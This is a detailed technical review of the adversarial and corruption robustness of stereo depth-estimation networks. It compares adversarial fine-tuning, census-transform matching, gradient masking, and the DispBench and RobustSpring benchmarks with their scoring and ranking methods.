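Both the training and these tests used single-step FGSM. Wong and colleagues did not attack the fine-tuned networks with I-FGSM, although it had done far more damage than FGSM to the original DeepPruner. A stronger attack might therefore raise the D1 far above 13.01%.

Training against a single-step attack can also make that attack a worse test of robustness. Suppose that brightening a certain group of pixels by 0.01 causes a large error, while brightening it by 0.02 causes none. FGSM at ε = 0.02 always takes the full step and misses the error, but an attack with steps of 0.002 can find it on the way. Fine-tuning on FGSM images lowers the loss only where the single step lands. The network can do this by becoming stable throughout the perturbation budget, or by gradient masking, in which the damaging perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer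 lead to them.

The table contains a possible sign of gradient masking. After training at ε = 0.002, both networks made fewer errors on perturbations computed from their new weights than on those computed from their old weights. An attacker who knows the new weights should do at least as well as one who knows only the old weights, since both could use the old perturbations. Wong and colleagues attribute the result to small perturbations regularising the network, but gradient masking or a poor linear approximation in FGSM would produce the same pattern. An iterative attack on the fine-tuned networks would help separate these explanations.

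Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that this kind of training can work. They fine-tuned PSMNet, GANet and LEAStereo for 20 epochs on KITTI 2015 images perturbed by three-step PGD, then tested them against a 20-step attack. When the attack perturbed the two images independently at ε = 0.03, 4–6% of pixels had disparity errors above 3 pixels, compared with 64–90% before fine-tuning. They also applied one-step and three-step training to a network of their own with learned matching features. Under a 20-step attack that made the same change to matching pixels, its error was 2.46% after one-step training and 1.91% after three-step training. Training with FGSM therefore doesn't always produce a false sense of safety, and the networks that Wong and colleagues fine-tuned may be more robust than their tests can establish.

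### Other streets and other attacks

Cheng and colleagues trained and attacked these networks on the same 200 street scenes. When they tested the fine-tuned PSMNet on KITTI 2012 with shared perturbations at ε = 0.03, its error was 6.72%, compared with 1.40% on KITTI 2015. The attack does not explain all of this increase, because the clean error also rose, from 0.66% to 3.03%.

Fine-tuning protected against faint perturbations but not against patches. In the ten scenes with digitally inserted patches, it raised the error over the whole image from 4.46% to 8.59% for PSMNet, from 9.09% to 11.98% for GANet and from 6.18% to 11.72% for LEAStereo. Higher error on clean images accounts for only about one percentage point of each increase.

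Training on patches can help against patches of the same kind. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* rules out full adversarial training with PatchHunter because the search for a patch takes hundreds of steps for every batch of training images. Its developers instead fine-tuned PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and Mocha-Stereo for 6,000 steps on KITTI images with known patch patterns. The networks became strongly robust to those patterns, but an attacker can still search the combinations of shape, colour and texture that were not in the training set.

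### The cost in clean accuracy

In image classification, training on perturbed images usually lowers accuracy on clean ones. Wong and colleagues found almost no such loss for stereo. Training at ε = 0.002 left the clean error of PSMNet and AANet essentially unchanged, and training at ε = 0.02 raised clean errors by about 0.4 percentage points.

Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn everything from its training images, so training on perturbed examples alters its early filters and makes them less precise. A stereo network relies on matching for precision on textured surfaces that both cameras see. They expect training on perturbed examples to leave this matching largely unaffected and mainly to regularise how the network fills in depth elsewhere.

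If this were right, fine errors on clean images should hardly increase. Cheng and colleagues report errors at two thresholds, so we can check this. The table compares errors on clean images before and after their three-step training.

| Network | Error above 1 pixel, before and after | Error above 3 pixels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 2.00%, 8.04% | 0.16%, 0.66% |
| GANet | 1.42%, 6.47% | 0.10%, 0.63% |
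| LEAStereo | 4.54%, 9.89% | 0.42%, 0.99% |

At the 3-pixel threshold, the increase is 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.4 that Wong and colleagues found. At the 1-pixel threshold, it is 5 to 6 points. Most of the added errors are therefore between 1 and 3 pixels. D1 does not count these, although they matter for distant objects. In *Stereopagnosia*, D1 could have missed even larger errors because the images were shrunken.

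The two studies differ in ways that may exaggerate the contrast. Cheng and colleagues tested on images that the networks had already trained on, so the errors before fine-tuning were unusually low. They appear to have fine-tuned on perturbed images alone, with no control network fine-tuned on clean images. But the loss of accuracy on clean images also grew with the strength of the training attack. In their own network with learned matching features, the clean 1-pixel outlier rate was 4.24% before adversarial training, 6.97% after one-step training, 7.67% after three-step and 10.36% after nine-step. Stereo networks seem to keep their accuracy on clean images mainly when the training attack is weak and the error threshold is loose.

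### Comparing features explicitly

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but not its design, which Wong and colleagues thought also affected robustness. They based this on PSMNet, which doesn't explicitly compare left and right features and had higher errors under FGSM than DeepPruner and AANet, which do. The comparison in DeepPruner and AANet is a fixed operation that the attack can't alter, so Wong and colleagues argued that the perturbation mostly disturbs how these networks fill in depth.

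That fixed operation still takes learned features as input, and an attack such as Wang and colleagues' can change those features directly. The three networks also differ in other ways, so their ranking can't show that the comparison step is the cause.

Berger and colleagues addressed this by retraining variants of all three architectures. They report that suitable components reduced the effect of adversaries by up to 60.5%, about as much as fine-tuning on perturbed images, and improved robustness to common corruptions by 70% on average. Such a redesign has the advantage of not depending on one type of training attack. But 60.5% is the best case, and a reduction of that size would still leave PSMNet with a D1 of about 37% under the universal tile that raised its D1 from 4.25% to 87.72%.

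### Matching without learned features

Cheng and colleagues removed learned features from the comparison. Their network fills its cost volume using the census transform, a descriptor from 1994 that records only whether each neighbouring pixel is at least as bright as the central one. The table shows the transform applied to the 3 × 3 patch in their paper. The patch's central pixel has a brightness of 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. The last two columns show which bits a perturbation could change.

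| Neighbour | Brightness | Difference from centre | Bit | Can change at ε = 0.03? | Can change at ε = 0.06? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 124 | +60 | 1 | no | no |
| Top | 74 | +10 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Top right | 32 | −32 | 0 | no | no |
| Left | 124 | +60 | 1 | no | no |
| Right | 18 | −46 | 0 | no | no |
| Bottom left | 157 | +93 | 1 | no | no |
| Bottom | 116 | +52 | 1 | no | no |
| Bottom right | 84 | +20 | 1 | no | yes |

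Reading the patch row by row gives 11010111. The network compares two patches by counting the positions where their bits differ (the Hamming distance).

The bits don't record how much brighter or darker a neighbour is. Suppose the right camera has less contrast, so that every brightness value is half the original plus 20. The centre becomes 52 and its neighbours 82, 57, 36, 82, 29, 98.5, 78 and 62. All eight bits stay the same, so the Hamming distance is 0, even though the nine brightness values differ by 246.5 in total. *CBMV* (Batsos, 2018) notes that the census transform is invariant to any change that preserves the order of the brightness values in the window.

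The same property limits an attacker. A perturbation can raise the centre by ε and lower a neighbour by ε, so it can close a gap of at most 2ε. At ε = 0.03, that is 15.3 brightness steps, enough to change one of the eight bits here. At ε = 0.06, it is 30.6 steps, enough for two. This limit holds for every attack, but it applies only to the bits. Later layers could still turn a small change in them into a large disparity error. On a blank wall, where neighbouring pixels differ by a step or two, almost every bit can change. The transform therefore gives little protection in such areas, where stereo networks are already weakest.

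A shared perturbation, which makes the same change to both pixels of a matching pair, has even less effect. If the centre pixel and its neighbour lie on the same flat surface, any bit that changes in the left patch also changes in the right one, so the Hamming distance of the correct match stays the same. The attacker can still lower the Hamming distance of a wrong candidate.

The full network compares windows of nine sizes, from 3 to 11 pixels wide, so each candidate disparity has nine scores. Three-dimensional convolutions then aggregate the scores, much as in PSMNet. Bits alone can't resolve blank surfaces, glass or occluded areas, so one version adds context in the form of learned features from the left image only.

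### How the census network performed

The table shows the share of pixels on KITTI 2015 with an error above 3 pixels under attack. The same attacks raised this share to between 29% and 90% on the published versions of PSMNet, GANet and LEAStereo.

| Network | Clean images | Shared perturbation, ε = 0.03 | Shared perturbation, ε = 0.06 | Independent perturbations, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, no context | 0.32% | 2.46% | 8.05% | 16.30% |
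| Census with context | 0.27% | 3.75% | 6.17% | 11.29% |
| PSMNet, adversarially fine-tuned | 0.66% | 1.40% | 3.08% | 4.14% |
| Census with context, adversarially fine-tuned | 0.52% | 1.39% | 2.00% | 3.99% |

The census network, without adversarial training, was far more robust than the published networks, but the fine-tuned PSMNet did even better under attack. Cheng and colleagues call the two approaches comparable, which is fair for the 1-pixel outlier rate under independent perturbations, about 36% for both.

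The redesign had a clearer advantage on KITTI 2012, whose images neither network had seen. Under shared perturbations at ε = 0.06, the census network with context had an error of 10.50%, compared with 12.28% for the fine-tuned PSMNet, and its error on clean images was only a third as high. The advantage was also clearer in the patch experiment, where the census network's error rose only from 0.46% to 0.85%. Combining adversarial fine-tuning with the census transform gave the lowest error on KITTI 2012, at 5.95%.

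The shared perturbation did not alter points visible only in the left image, but it could alter points visible only in the right image. When Cheng and colleagues protected those as well, PSMNet's error at ε = 0.03 fell from 54.80% to 5.12%, and the error of the census network with context fell from 3.75% to 0.75%. Much of the damage to PSMNet therefore depended on changes to parts of the right image that have no true match in the left. This weakens the claim that learned features fail at matching, although PSMNet's error at ε = 0.06 was still 30.08% with both sets of points protected.

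The census transform also helped with unfamiliar images. After training only on the synthetic Scene Flow collection, the version with context had an error of 6.31% on KITTI 2015, compared with 10.48% for GANet, 13.90% for LEAStereo and 31.55% for PSMNet. On Middlebury, a set of real scenes unrelated to driving, the margin was smaller, with 10.05% for the census network and 11.40% for GANet.

Because these networks differ in more than their matching features, Cheng and colleagues also varied the scores inside their own architecture. The table again gives the share of errors above 3 pixels, here under an attack with shared perturbations at ε = 0.03.

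| Scores in the cost volume | Scene Flow, clean | KITTI 2015, clean, no fine-tuning | KITTI 2015, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features from both images | 3.75% | 26.76% | 15.23% |
| Absolute brightness differences | 4.02% | 9.69% | 18.20% |
| Census, one window size | 4.77% | 6.38% | 7.22% |
| Census, nine window sizes | 4.40% | 6.12% | 2.46% |
| Census, nine window sizes, with context | 3.70% | 6.31% | 3.75% |

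Comparing the first and last rows best isolates the effect of the matching features. Both versions were about equally accurate on their training data, but replacing learned features with census bits cut the error on unfamiliar streets and under attack to about a quarter.

After fine-tuning on KITTI, the census network was somewhat less accurate on clean images than the best networks at the time. Its error on the KITTI 2015 leaderboard was 2.39%, close to PSMNet's 2.32% but well above LEAStereo's 1.65%.

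### Robust or only hard to attack

The attacks in these tables use gradients, but the census transform has no gradient that an attacker can use. Each bit stays at 0 or 1 until the brightness difference changes sign, then jumps to the other value, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. *Local Similarity Pattern and Cost Self-Reassembling for Deep Stereo Matching Networks* (2021) gives this as the reason developers could not apply the transform to learned features. It also means that an attacker's backpropagation stops at the cost volume. Cheng and colleagues note that an ordinary gradient attack has no effect on the version without context.

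This is gradient masking by design, and a network that withstands an attack for this reason may still be vulnerable to other perturbations within the budget. Cheng and colleagues attribute the transform's advantage over plain brightness differences to its non-differentiability. The 2ε limit is a separate reason for robustness that doesn't depend on the attacker's method, but the experiments don't show how much of the robustness comes from each.

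A standard way around the problem is to attack a smooth stand-in for the step. Cheng and colleagues did this, and the results in the tables include it. They replaced the comparison of two brightness values a and b with

sigmoid(C · (a − b)), C = 100,000

(The printed formula has C outside the sigmoid, but the text describes multiplying the inputs by C.) The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so backpropagation can use its derivative. The attacker computes the perturbation on this smooth version.

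On Scene Flow images, with shared perturbations at ε = 0.03, replacing the census transform with a smooth version in the attack raised the error of the census network with context from 6.71% to 25.67%. GANet, LEAStereo and PSMNet had errors between 31% and 36% in the same test. Most of the census network's apparent advantage on this dataset disappeared once the attack had usable gradients, though a large advantage remained on KITTI.

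Even the smooth version may hide much of the gradient, because C is so large. On a scale from 0 to 1, two pixels one brightness step apart differ by 0.0039. Multiplying this by C (100,000) gives about 392, and sigmoid(392) differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks normally use can't represent such a small difference, so the computed derivative is exactly zero. Only pixels of almost identical brightness pass on a gradient, and these lie mostly in flat areas. This is an inference from the published constant, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a better attack could cause larger errors than those reported.

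Cheng and colleagues used the sigmoid to compute both the prediction and the gradient, and chose a large C to keep the bits close to 0 and 1. An attacker could instead keep the exact comparison for the prediction and use a much gentler sigmoid for the gradient. Perturbations computed for other networks, or a random search that needs no gradients, would provide further checks. If all of these attacks caused errors similar to those in the tables, the evidence that the census transform provides real robustness would be much stronger.

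Repeated patterns such as PatchHunter's would test a different weakness. The census bits repeat with the pattern, so several candidate matches have the same Hamming distance.

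## How corrupted stereo images are made and scored

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail in thick fog. Recording stereo images in bad conditions together with their true disparities is slow and expensive, so benchmark developers usually degrade clean images with software.

Two benchmarks from May 2025 corrupt stereo images and score the results, but they differ at almost every step. *DispBench* applies the fifteen common corruptions, while *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the corruptions for stereo video. The final version of *RobustSpring* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

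| | DispBench | RobustSpring |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Validation images of FlyingThings3D and KITTI 2015 | 2,000 test frames of Spring (1,000 stereo pairs) |
| Corruptions | 15 | 20 |
| Severity levels | 5 | 1 |
| Relation between the two views | Same type and severity | Consistent over time, between cameras and in depth where this makes sense |
| Score | EPE against ground truth | Difference between clean and corrupted predictions |
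| Summary | Mean over all corruptions at each severity | Average, median and Schulze ranking |

### Corrupting each image on its own

A *DispBench* user chooses a network, a dataset and a severity from 1 to 5. The software applies each of the fifteen corruptions to both images of every validation pair, runs the network on the corrupted pairs and computes the EPE against the ground truth. It then averages the fifteen errors. A full evaluation on one dataset requires 75 corrupted versions of the validation images, plus the clean images. The plots show the clean images as severity 0.

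Agnihotri and colleagues used checkpoints published by the networks' developers. They had four for FlyingThings3D but only two for KITTI 2015 (GWCNet and STTR), and lacked the computing power to train more.

Both images receive the same type of corruption at the same severity, but the paper doesn't specify whether they also receive the same random pattern. For snow, identical flakes at the same positions in both images would match at a disparity of 0, as if they were infinitely far away, while flakes generated separately for each image would have no correct match. In a real snowfall, a flake 2 m from KITTI's cameras would have a disparity of about 195 pixels.

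The software also has no depth information, so its fog can't thicken with distance. Other researchers have developed 3D common corruptions that use depth, but Agnihotri and colleagues left them out because they take too much computation.

### Consistency over time, between cameras and in depth

RobustSpring includes the same fifteen types of corruption and adds saturation, Gaussian blur, speckle noise, rain and spatter (drops of liquid on the lens). Oei and colleagues made sixteen of the twenty corruptions consistent in at least one way.

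A time-consistent corruption changes smoothly from one video frame to the next. Frost, for example, keeps a coherent pattern on each lens over time, but the two lenses have different patterns. A stereo-consistent corruption affects both cameras equally. The brightness corruption, for example, adds 0.39 to every pixel value in both images, on a scale from 0 to 1. A depth-consistent corruption is part of the three-dimensional scene. Each snowflake follows a path through the air, and the software draws it from each camera's viewpoint, so a nearby flake has a larger disparity than a distant one.

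These choices determine how a corruption affects matching. The shared brightness change mostly preserves photometric consistency, because matching points remain equally bright. However, it erases texture on light surfaces, where every value above 0.61 reaches the maximum. Frost breaks photometric consistency, because a point may be behind ice in the left image and visible in the right. A snowflake looks the same in both images but hides a different part of the background in each, which creates new occlusions.

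RobustSpring needs corruptions that are consistent over time because it also tests optical flow and scene flow, the three-dimensional motion of visible points between frames. This consistency does not affect a stereo network that processes one pair at a time.

The four kinds of noise have none of these consistencies. The software draws them separately for every image, just as random noise differs between two real sensors. Elastic distortion, which gives the scene an underwater look, is smooth over time but not matched between the cameras. If the two images ripple differently, matching points can end up on different rows, and stereo networks search only along a single row. Part of the error under this corruption may therefore come from broken rectification, which can happen when a real camera is knocked out of alignment but not through an ordinary loss of image quality.

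### Formulas for noise, contrast and fog

In the formulas below, I is the original pixel value and Î the corrupted one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gaussian noise, RobustSpring uses

Î = I + 0.115 · n

where the software draws n from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, separately for each value. The noise has a standard deviation of about 29 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. This is 23 times as strong as the Gaussian noise that Wong and colleagues used as a control at their largest budget. Because the noise in the two images is independent, the difference between two matching pixels has a standard deviation of √2 · 0.115, or about 41 steps.

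The contrast corruption moves every value towards the mean of the image:

Î = 0.16 · (I − mean) + mean

Two neighbouring pixels that were 20 brightness steps apart are now 3.2 steps apart. The factor of 0.16 is the same for both cameras, but their images can have different means. Suppose the left image has a mean of 0.50 and the right one, which shows a little more sky, has a mean of 0.52. If the software computes the mean separately for each image, as the formula suggests, a point that looked the same in both will differ by 0.84 · 0.02, or about 4 steps, which is more than the 3.2 steps between the neighbouring pixels. A stereo-consistent corruption can therefore still weaken photometric consistency.

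Fog reduces the light that arrives from a surface and adds light scattered by the fog itself. RobustSpring uses the Koschmieder model, a standard formula for this effect:

Î = I · t + l · (1 − t), with t = exp(−D · ln 20 / d_m)

Here D is the distance to the surface, l is the brightness of the sky (0.8) and d_m is the visibility (45 m). The factor t is the share of the surface's light that remains. At 45 m, the exponent is −ln 20, so t = 1/20, or 5%. At 15 m, a third of that distance, t is the cube root of 1/20, or about 37%. The table shows what happens to a dark surface (brightness 0.2) and a light one (0.6), which are 102 brightness steps apart in clear air.

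| Distance | Surface's light that remains | Dark surface in fog | Light surface in fog | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 72% | 0.37 | 0.66 | 73 steps |
| 15 m | 37% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 38 steps |
| 45 m | 5% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 5 steps |
| 90 m | 0.25% | 0.80 | 0.80 | less than 1 step |

At 90 m, an 8-bit image would store both surfaces as the same value, and no method could match them. Matching points have the same depth in both rectified images, so they receive the same amount of fog and remain photometrically consistent. Fog makes matching harder because it reduces contrast, and this effect grows with distance.

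Fog, snow and rain need a depth map, but Spring keeps the ground truth of its test frames secret. Oei and colleagues therefore estimated the disparities with MS-RAFT+, a matching network that had an EPE of 1.09 pixels and a D1 of 5.60% on Spring's validation images. For snow and rain, they also estimated the camera's path with COLMAP, a program that reconstructs camera positions from images. They did this to avoid leaking the ground truth. The fog formula shows how a leak could happen. Anyone with both the clean and the foggy image can solve it for the distance:

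D = −(d_m / ln 20) · ln((Î − l)/(I − l))

This calculation would recover much of the secret ground truth if the fog were generated from the true depth map, but with estimated depth it recovers only the estimates.

### Choosing the strength

Oei and colleagues adjusted the settings of each corruption until the corrupted images reached a target score on the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, and equals 1 if the images are identical. The target was 0.7 for colour, blur, quality and weather corruptions, and 0.2 for noise. SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur, so noisy images at 0.7 would have looked much less degraded than blurred images with the same score. The final scores were 0.20 to 0.22 for noise and 0.70 to 0.75 for the other corruptions.

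A user study supports these targets. In each comparison, participants saw a clean Spring frame and three corrupted versions with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, in random order. They chose the version that looked "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still plausible and close to the original. The study covered contrast, fog, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation. Across 14 sessions of ten comparisons each, participants picked the benchmark's setting 87% of the time on average, and at least 70% of the time in every session.

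The targets of 0.7 and 0.2 predate the study, since the first version of *RobustSpring* (Schmalfuss, Oei and colleagues, 2025) used them but reported no study. The three options were far apart, so the result supports 0.7 over 0.95 and 0.2, but not over 0.6 or 0.8. Participants compared different strengths of one corruption and never judged whether, for example, the fog was as strong as the pixelation. The study is therefore better evidence that each corruption is moderate than that all of them are equally strong.

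Corruptions that look equally severe to people may not be equally hard for stereo matching. SSIM compares each corrupted image with its own clean version, so it doesn't measure whether the left and right images still agree. By SSIM, frost is slightly milder than the brightness corruption (0.73 versus 0.70). But frost can make matching points look completely different in the two images, while the brightness corruption leaves them equally bright.

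RobustSpring has only one severity level because of the amount of data. The predictions of a single scene flow model on all twenty corruptions take up 2.1 terabytes, and five levels would take five times as much. With one level, the benchmark can't show how errors grow with severity. If one network's EPE rises steadily from 1 to 3 pixels over five levels, and another's is the same up to the third level but then jumps to 30, a test at the third level alone would rate them as equal. DispBench would show the jump, as well as any change in the ranking of two networks as severity increases.

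### From a ratio to a stability score

Oei and colleagues base their score on Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical way to limit how fast a function can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a network f, a clean image I and a corrupted image Iᶜ, they write the ratio as

Lᶜ = ‖f(I) − f(Iᶜ)‖ / ‖I − Iᶜ‖

The ratio divides the change in the predicted disparities by the change in the pixel values. A low ratio means that the prediction changes little in response to the corruption. The ratio describes only this one pair of images. Another input could produce a higher ratio, and an adversarial attack in effect searches for such an input.

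The final score omits the denominator:

Rᶜ = M[f(I), f(Iᶜ)]

M is an ordinary error metric that compares the prediction on corrupted images with the prediction on clean images instead of the ground truth. For stereo, the benchmark reports the mean absolute difference, the share of pixels whose disparity changes by more than 1 pixel, and D1. Oei and colleagues call the score "corruption robustness", although a high value means the network is unstable.

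They justify dropping the denominator by saying that the SSIM calibration makes all corrupted images differ from the clean ones by a similar amount. This is only roughly true, because SSIM and the denominator measure different things. The brightness corruption changes most pixel values by 0.39, while Gaussian noise typically changes them by about 0.115. If a network's predictions moved by 2 pixels under both, its ratio would be around three times as high for the noise, but its stability scores would be equal.

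Omitting the denominator doesn't change how networks rank on a single corruption, because all networks receive the same images and the denominator would divide every score by the same number. The omission can change the ranking only when someone averages scores over several corruptions, because the denominator would give the corruptions different weights.

### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

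A stability score measures how much a network's prediction changes when the image is corrupted, so it can worsen while the depth estimate improves. Suppose the true disparity of a point is 40 pixels, and a network predicts 50 on the clean image and 41 on the corrupted one. The prediction has changed by 9 pixels, so the network counts as unstable at this point, even though its error has fallen from 10 pixels to 1.

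Oei and colleagues accept this and argue that accuracy and stability should be measured separately. A model that always outputs the same value is perfectly stable but useless, so stability is only valuable alongside accuracy. But measuring error against ground truth on corrupted images mixes the two. Two networks with an EPE of 5 pixels in fog may have had errors of 1 and 4 pixels on clean images, in which case fog degraded the first far more. RobustSpring therefore supplements Spring's existing accuracy benchmark, so that researchers can report both qualities on the same scenes.

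They also argue that ground truth becomes ambiguous when a corruption changes the scene. Suppose a snowflake 2 m from the camera covers part of a wall 39 m away. With KITTI's cameras, the correct disparity for the covered area could be 195 pixels (the snowflake) or 10 pixels (the wall). The useful answer depends on the application. A driver wants the snow ignored, while a film editor may want it treated as part of the scene.

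Using the stability score doesn't really avoid this decision, because the reference is the network's prediction on the clean image, which shows the wall. If a network correctly measures the distance to the flake, its prediction differs from the reference by 185 pixels and counts as unstable. Oei and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate method could score badly for this reason.

They tested how much the pixels covered by rain or snow matter by excluding them from the scores. Rain touched about 90% of the image, but excluding all rain pixels changed the scores of optical-flow networks by at most 5%. Snow covered about 60%, and excluding it lowered the scores by up to 25%. Most of the instability therefore came from wrong predictions in the background near the particles, which are failures under either definition. They did not report the same test for stereo.

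Zoom blur raises a similar problem without adding objects. RobustSpring averages the original image with copies enlarged by up to 24%. Enlarging both images of a pair increases every disparity by the same percentage, so a point with a disparity of 40 pixels has disparities of up to almost 50 in the copies. A network that returned 44 would be making a sensible match, but both benchmarks would penalize the 4-pixel difference. This follows from the formula, and neither paper discusses it.

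Most other corruptions, such as a change in brightness or sensor noise, don't alter the true distances in the scene, so an ideal network would return the correct distances before and after and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. The claim by Oei and colleagues that an accurate model varies with any change to its input, and is therefore not robust, holds only if the change affects the geometry of the scene. In all other cases, the strongest reason to use ground truth is practical, because a car has to brake at the right distance and a wrong estimate doesn't help it do so, even if that estimate stays the same in the rain.

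When the true disparity doesn't change, the two measurements can be combined. Let E be the mean absolute error on clean images and S the mean absolute change in the prediction. By the triangle inequality,

|E − S| ≤ error under perturbation ≤ E + S

In the example above, E is 10 and S is 9, so the error on the corrupted image must lie between 1 and 19 pixels, and it is in fact 1. The range is narrow when one of the two numbers is much larger than the other. For example, RAFT-Stereo had a clean error of 3.02 pixels on Spring and a stability score of 20.44 pixels under Gaussian noise, so its error on the noisy images must have been roughly 17 to 23 pixels. Under the brightness corruption its score was 2.13, so its error was between 0.9 and 5.2 pixels, and the depth could have become better or worse. A stability score is thus a good substitute for the error when a network fails badly, but not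 when the corruption is mild.

A stability score can also cover every pixel of a real image, whereas an error measured against KITTI's ground truth leaves out most of the sky and other areas where the laser data has gaps.

### Turning many scores into one ranking

*DispBench* averages the EPE over all fifteen corruptions, so a few of them can dominate the result. Agnihotri and colleagues found errors as high as 100 pixels under noise. If the three noise corruptions each gave an EPE of 100 pixels and the other twelve gave 2, the mean would be 21.6, and noise would account for 93% of it. The paper also plots each corruption separately, and these plots are more informative when a few corruptions dominate the mean.

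RobustSpring reports the average, the median and a ranking by the Schulze method, a voting system. The table shows invented stability scores for three networks, chosen so that each method ranks a different network first.

| Corruption | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Blur | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| JPEG | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Rain | 6 | 40 | 20 |
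| **Average** | **6.0** | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| **Median** | 6 | **3** | 5 |

Network A has the best average because it never fails badly. Network B has the best median because the median ignores how large its two worst scores are. The Schulze method treats each corruption as a ballot that ranks the networks from lowest score to highest. Network C wins because it beats A on three of the five corruptions and B on three. If B's score in rain rose from 40 to 400, its average would rise to 87.2, but its median and the number of comparisons it wins would stay the same.

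Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose that, out of twenty corruptions, X beats Y on 12, Y beats Z on 13 and Z beats X on 11. The Schulze method resolves this by including indirect paths, where a path's strength is the smallest number of wins along it. The path from X through Y to Z has strength 12, while the direct path from Z to X has strength 11, so X ranks above Z. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the order X, Y, Z.

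When Oei and colleagues ranked nine optical-flow networks, the order changed considerably with the ranking method. FlowNet2 was eighth by average, third by median and fourth by the Schulze method. Rain and snow accounted for about three quarters of its average. GMFlow was second by average but fifth by the other two methods, because it had few extreme failures but was seldom the best. SEA-RAFT came first by all three methods. Oei and colleagues state that no model was fine-tuned on Spring, but their list of checkpoints gives "Spring" for SEA-RAFT, so it may have had an advantage.

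Oei and colleagues recommend the median as an easily computed approximation to the Schulze ranking, which has to be recomputed for all networks whenever a new one is added. But with twenty corruptions, the median is the mean of the tenth and eleventh scores in order of size, so it does not depend on how bad the nine worst scores are. RobustSpring has four noise and five weather corruptions, so a network could fail completely on all nine and still have an excellent median.

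All three methods also weight every corruption equally, so the result depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark contains. Noise, with four similar types, counts four times as much as fog. A developer of outdoor robots would do better to look up the scores for the conditions the robot will meet, and RobustSpring publishes results for each corruption.

### What researchers upload

Spring's accuracy benchmark already reduces uploads by keeping only about 1% of the predicted values. RobustSpring keeps a twentieth of that and also thins out the few "Hero frames" that Spring stores at full resolution for display, which leaves 0.05% of the data. This is about 1,000 pixels per image, so 2,000 disparity maps still supply about two million values per corruption. A scene flow model's predictions shrink from 2.1 terabytes to 1.2 gigabytes.

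Oei and colleagues tested the data reduction on the nine optical-flow networks. Average scores from the reduced data differed from those for all pixels by at most 0.01. Spring's original selection was less accurate. It gave too much weight to the full-resolution Hero frames, so SEA-RAFT's average came out as 3.19 pixels instead of 2.96. The test covers only averages over all corruptions, where small sampling errors can cancel out, and it doesn't include stereo.

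In the first version of the paper, Schmalfuss and colleagues wrote that robustness results "can be integrated" with Spring's public website. In the ICLR version, they describe the integration as complete but illustrate it with mock-ups. These show three new columns of average robustness scores beside the accuracy results, and a page for each method with its scores for every corruption.

A June 2026 copy of the front page of the Spring benchmark (2023) advertises robustness evaluation under the twenty corruptions and links to the images. Registered users may submit once an hour and up to three times in 30 days, a rule that dates from 2023. The page gives no separate instructions or limits for robustness results. According to the developers' description of the website's code, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Spring Benchmark Website*, the site "now also supports RobustSpring". These sources confirm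 that the images are public and that the organisers have announced support for uploads, but not that a public robustness ranking has any entries.

Such a ranking would rely heavily on participants' honesty. An accuracy benchmark can prevent cheating by keeping the ground truth secret, but RobustSpring compares a participant's predictions on corrupted images with their own predictions on the public clean images. Someone could submit the clean predictions again as the results for all twenty corruptions and receive a perfect score. RobustSpring provides no corrupted training images, to discourage participants from tuning their networks to the test. But the paper gives formulas and settings for most of the corruptions, so a participant could easily make similar training images.

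## Which corruptions break which models, and whether accurate models hold up better

Noise is among the most damaging corruptions in both benchmarks, but it affects some networks much more than others. These differences depend on training data as well as network design, and accuracy on clean images predicts them poorly.

### Noise, weather and digital corruptions in DispBench

DispBench (Agnihotri, Ansari et al., 2025) tested GWCNet, CFNet, STTR and the lighter version of STTR on corrupted validation images from FlyingThings3D. Noise raised the EPE to nearly 100 pixels, which makes a disparity map useless. Digital corruptions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression, did little harm by comparison. Weather corruptions caused larger errors in both versions of STTR than in the two convolutional networks.

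DispBench draws snowflakes without the disparities that real ones would have, so STTR may be weak against this artificial snow rather than real snow.

Only two checkpoints were available for KITTI 2015, and STTR had larger errors than GWCNet throughout. Part of this gap may already exist on clean images, because DispBench measures errors against ground truth. Agnihotri and colleagues published their results only as plots, so readers can only roughly separate the clean error from the error that corruptions add.

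### Six checkpoints in RobustSpring

Oei and colleagues publish exact scores for each corruption. They tested six checkpoints of four architectures: RAFT-Stereo, LEAStereo, GANet and ACVNet, a 2022 network that uses correlation scores to weight a concatenated cost volume. All four have a checkpoint trained on the synthetic Scene Flow dataset, and LEAStereo and GANet also have one trained on KITTI. None of the six was trained on Spring, the film that supplies the test images.

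The table below shows the published scores averaged within each family of corruptions. Each cell gives the mean absolute change in predicted disparity, followed by the share of pixels whose disparity changed enough to count as an outlier under D1. Both figures measure the stability of the predictions, not their error against ground truth.

| Checkpoint | Colour | Blur | Noise | Quality | Weather |
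|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo (Scene Flow) | 1.8 px, 2.5% | 3.2 px, 4.2% | 17.7 px, 23.6% | 20.3 px, 7.8% | 35.7 px, 18.1% |
| ACVNet (Scene Flow) | 6.1 px, 7.5% | 2.3 px, 3.5% | 49.5 px, 46.5% | 9.4 px, 9.1% | 11.9 px, 16.6% |
| LEAStereo (Scene Flow) | 1.9 px, 3.3% | 2.9 px, 4.0% | 81.8 px, 63.3% | 7.0 px, 8.6% | 13.9 px, 21.3% |
| GANet (Scene Flow) | 2.9 px, 4.7% | 3.5 px, 4.9% | 32.5 px, 44.3% | 5.1 px, 6.4% | 14.1 px, 24.7% |
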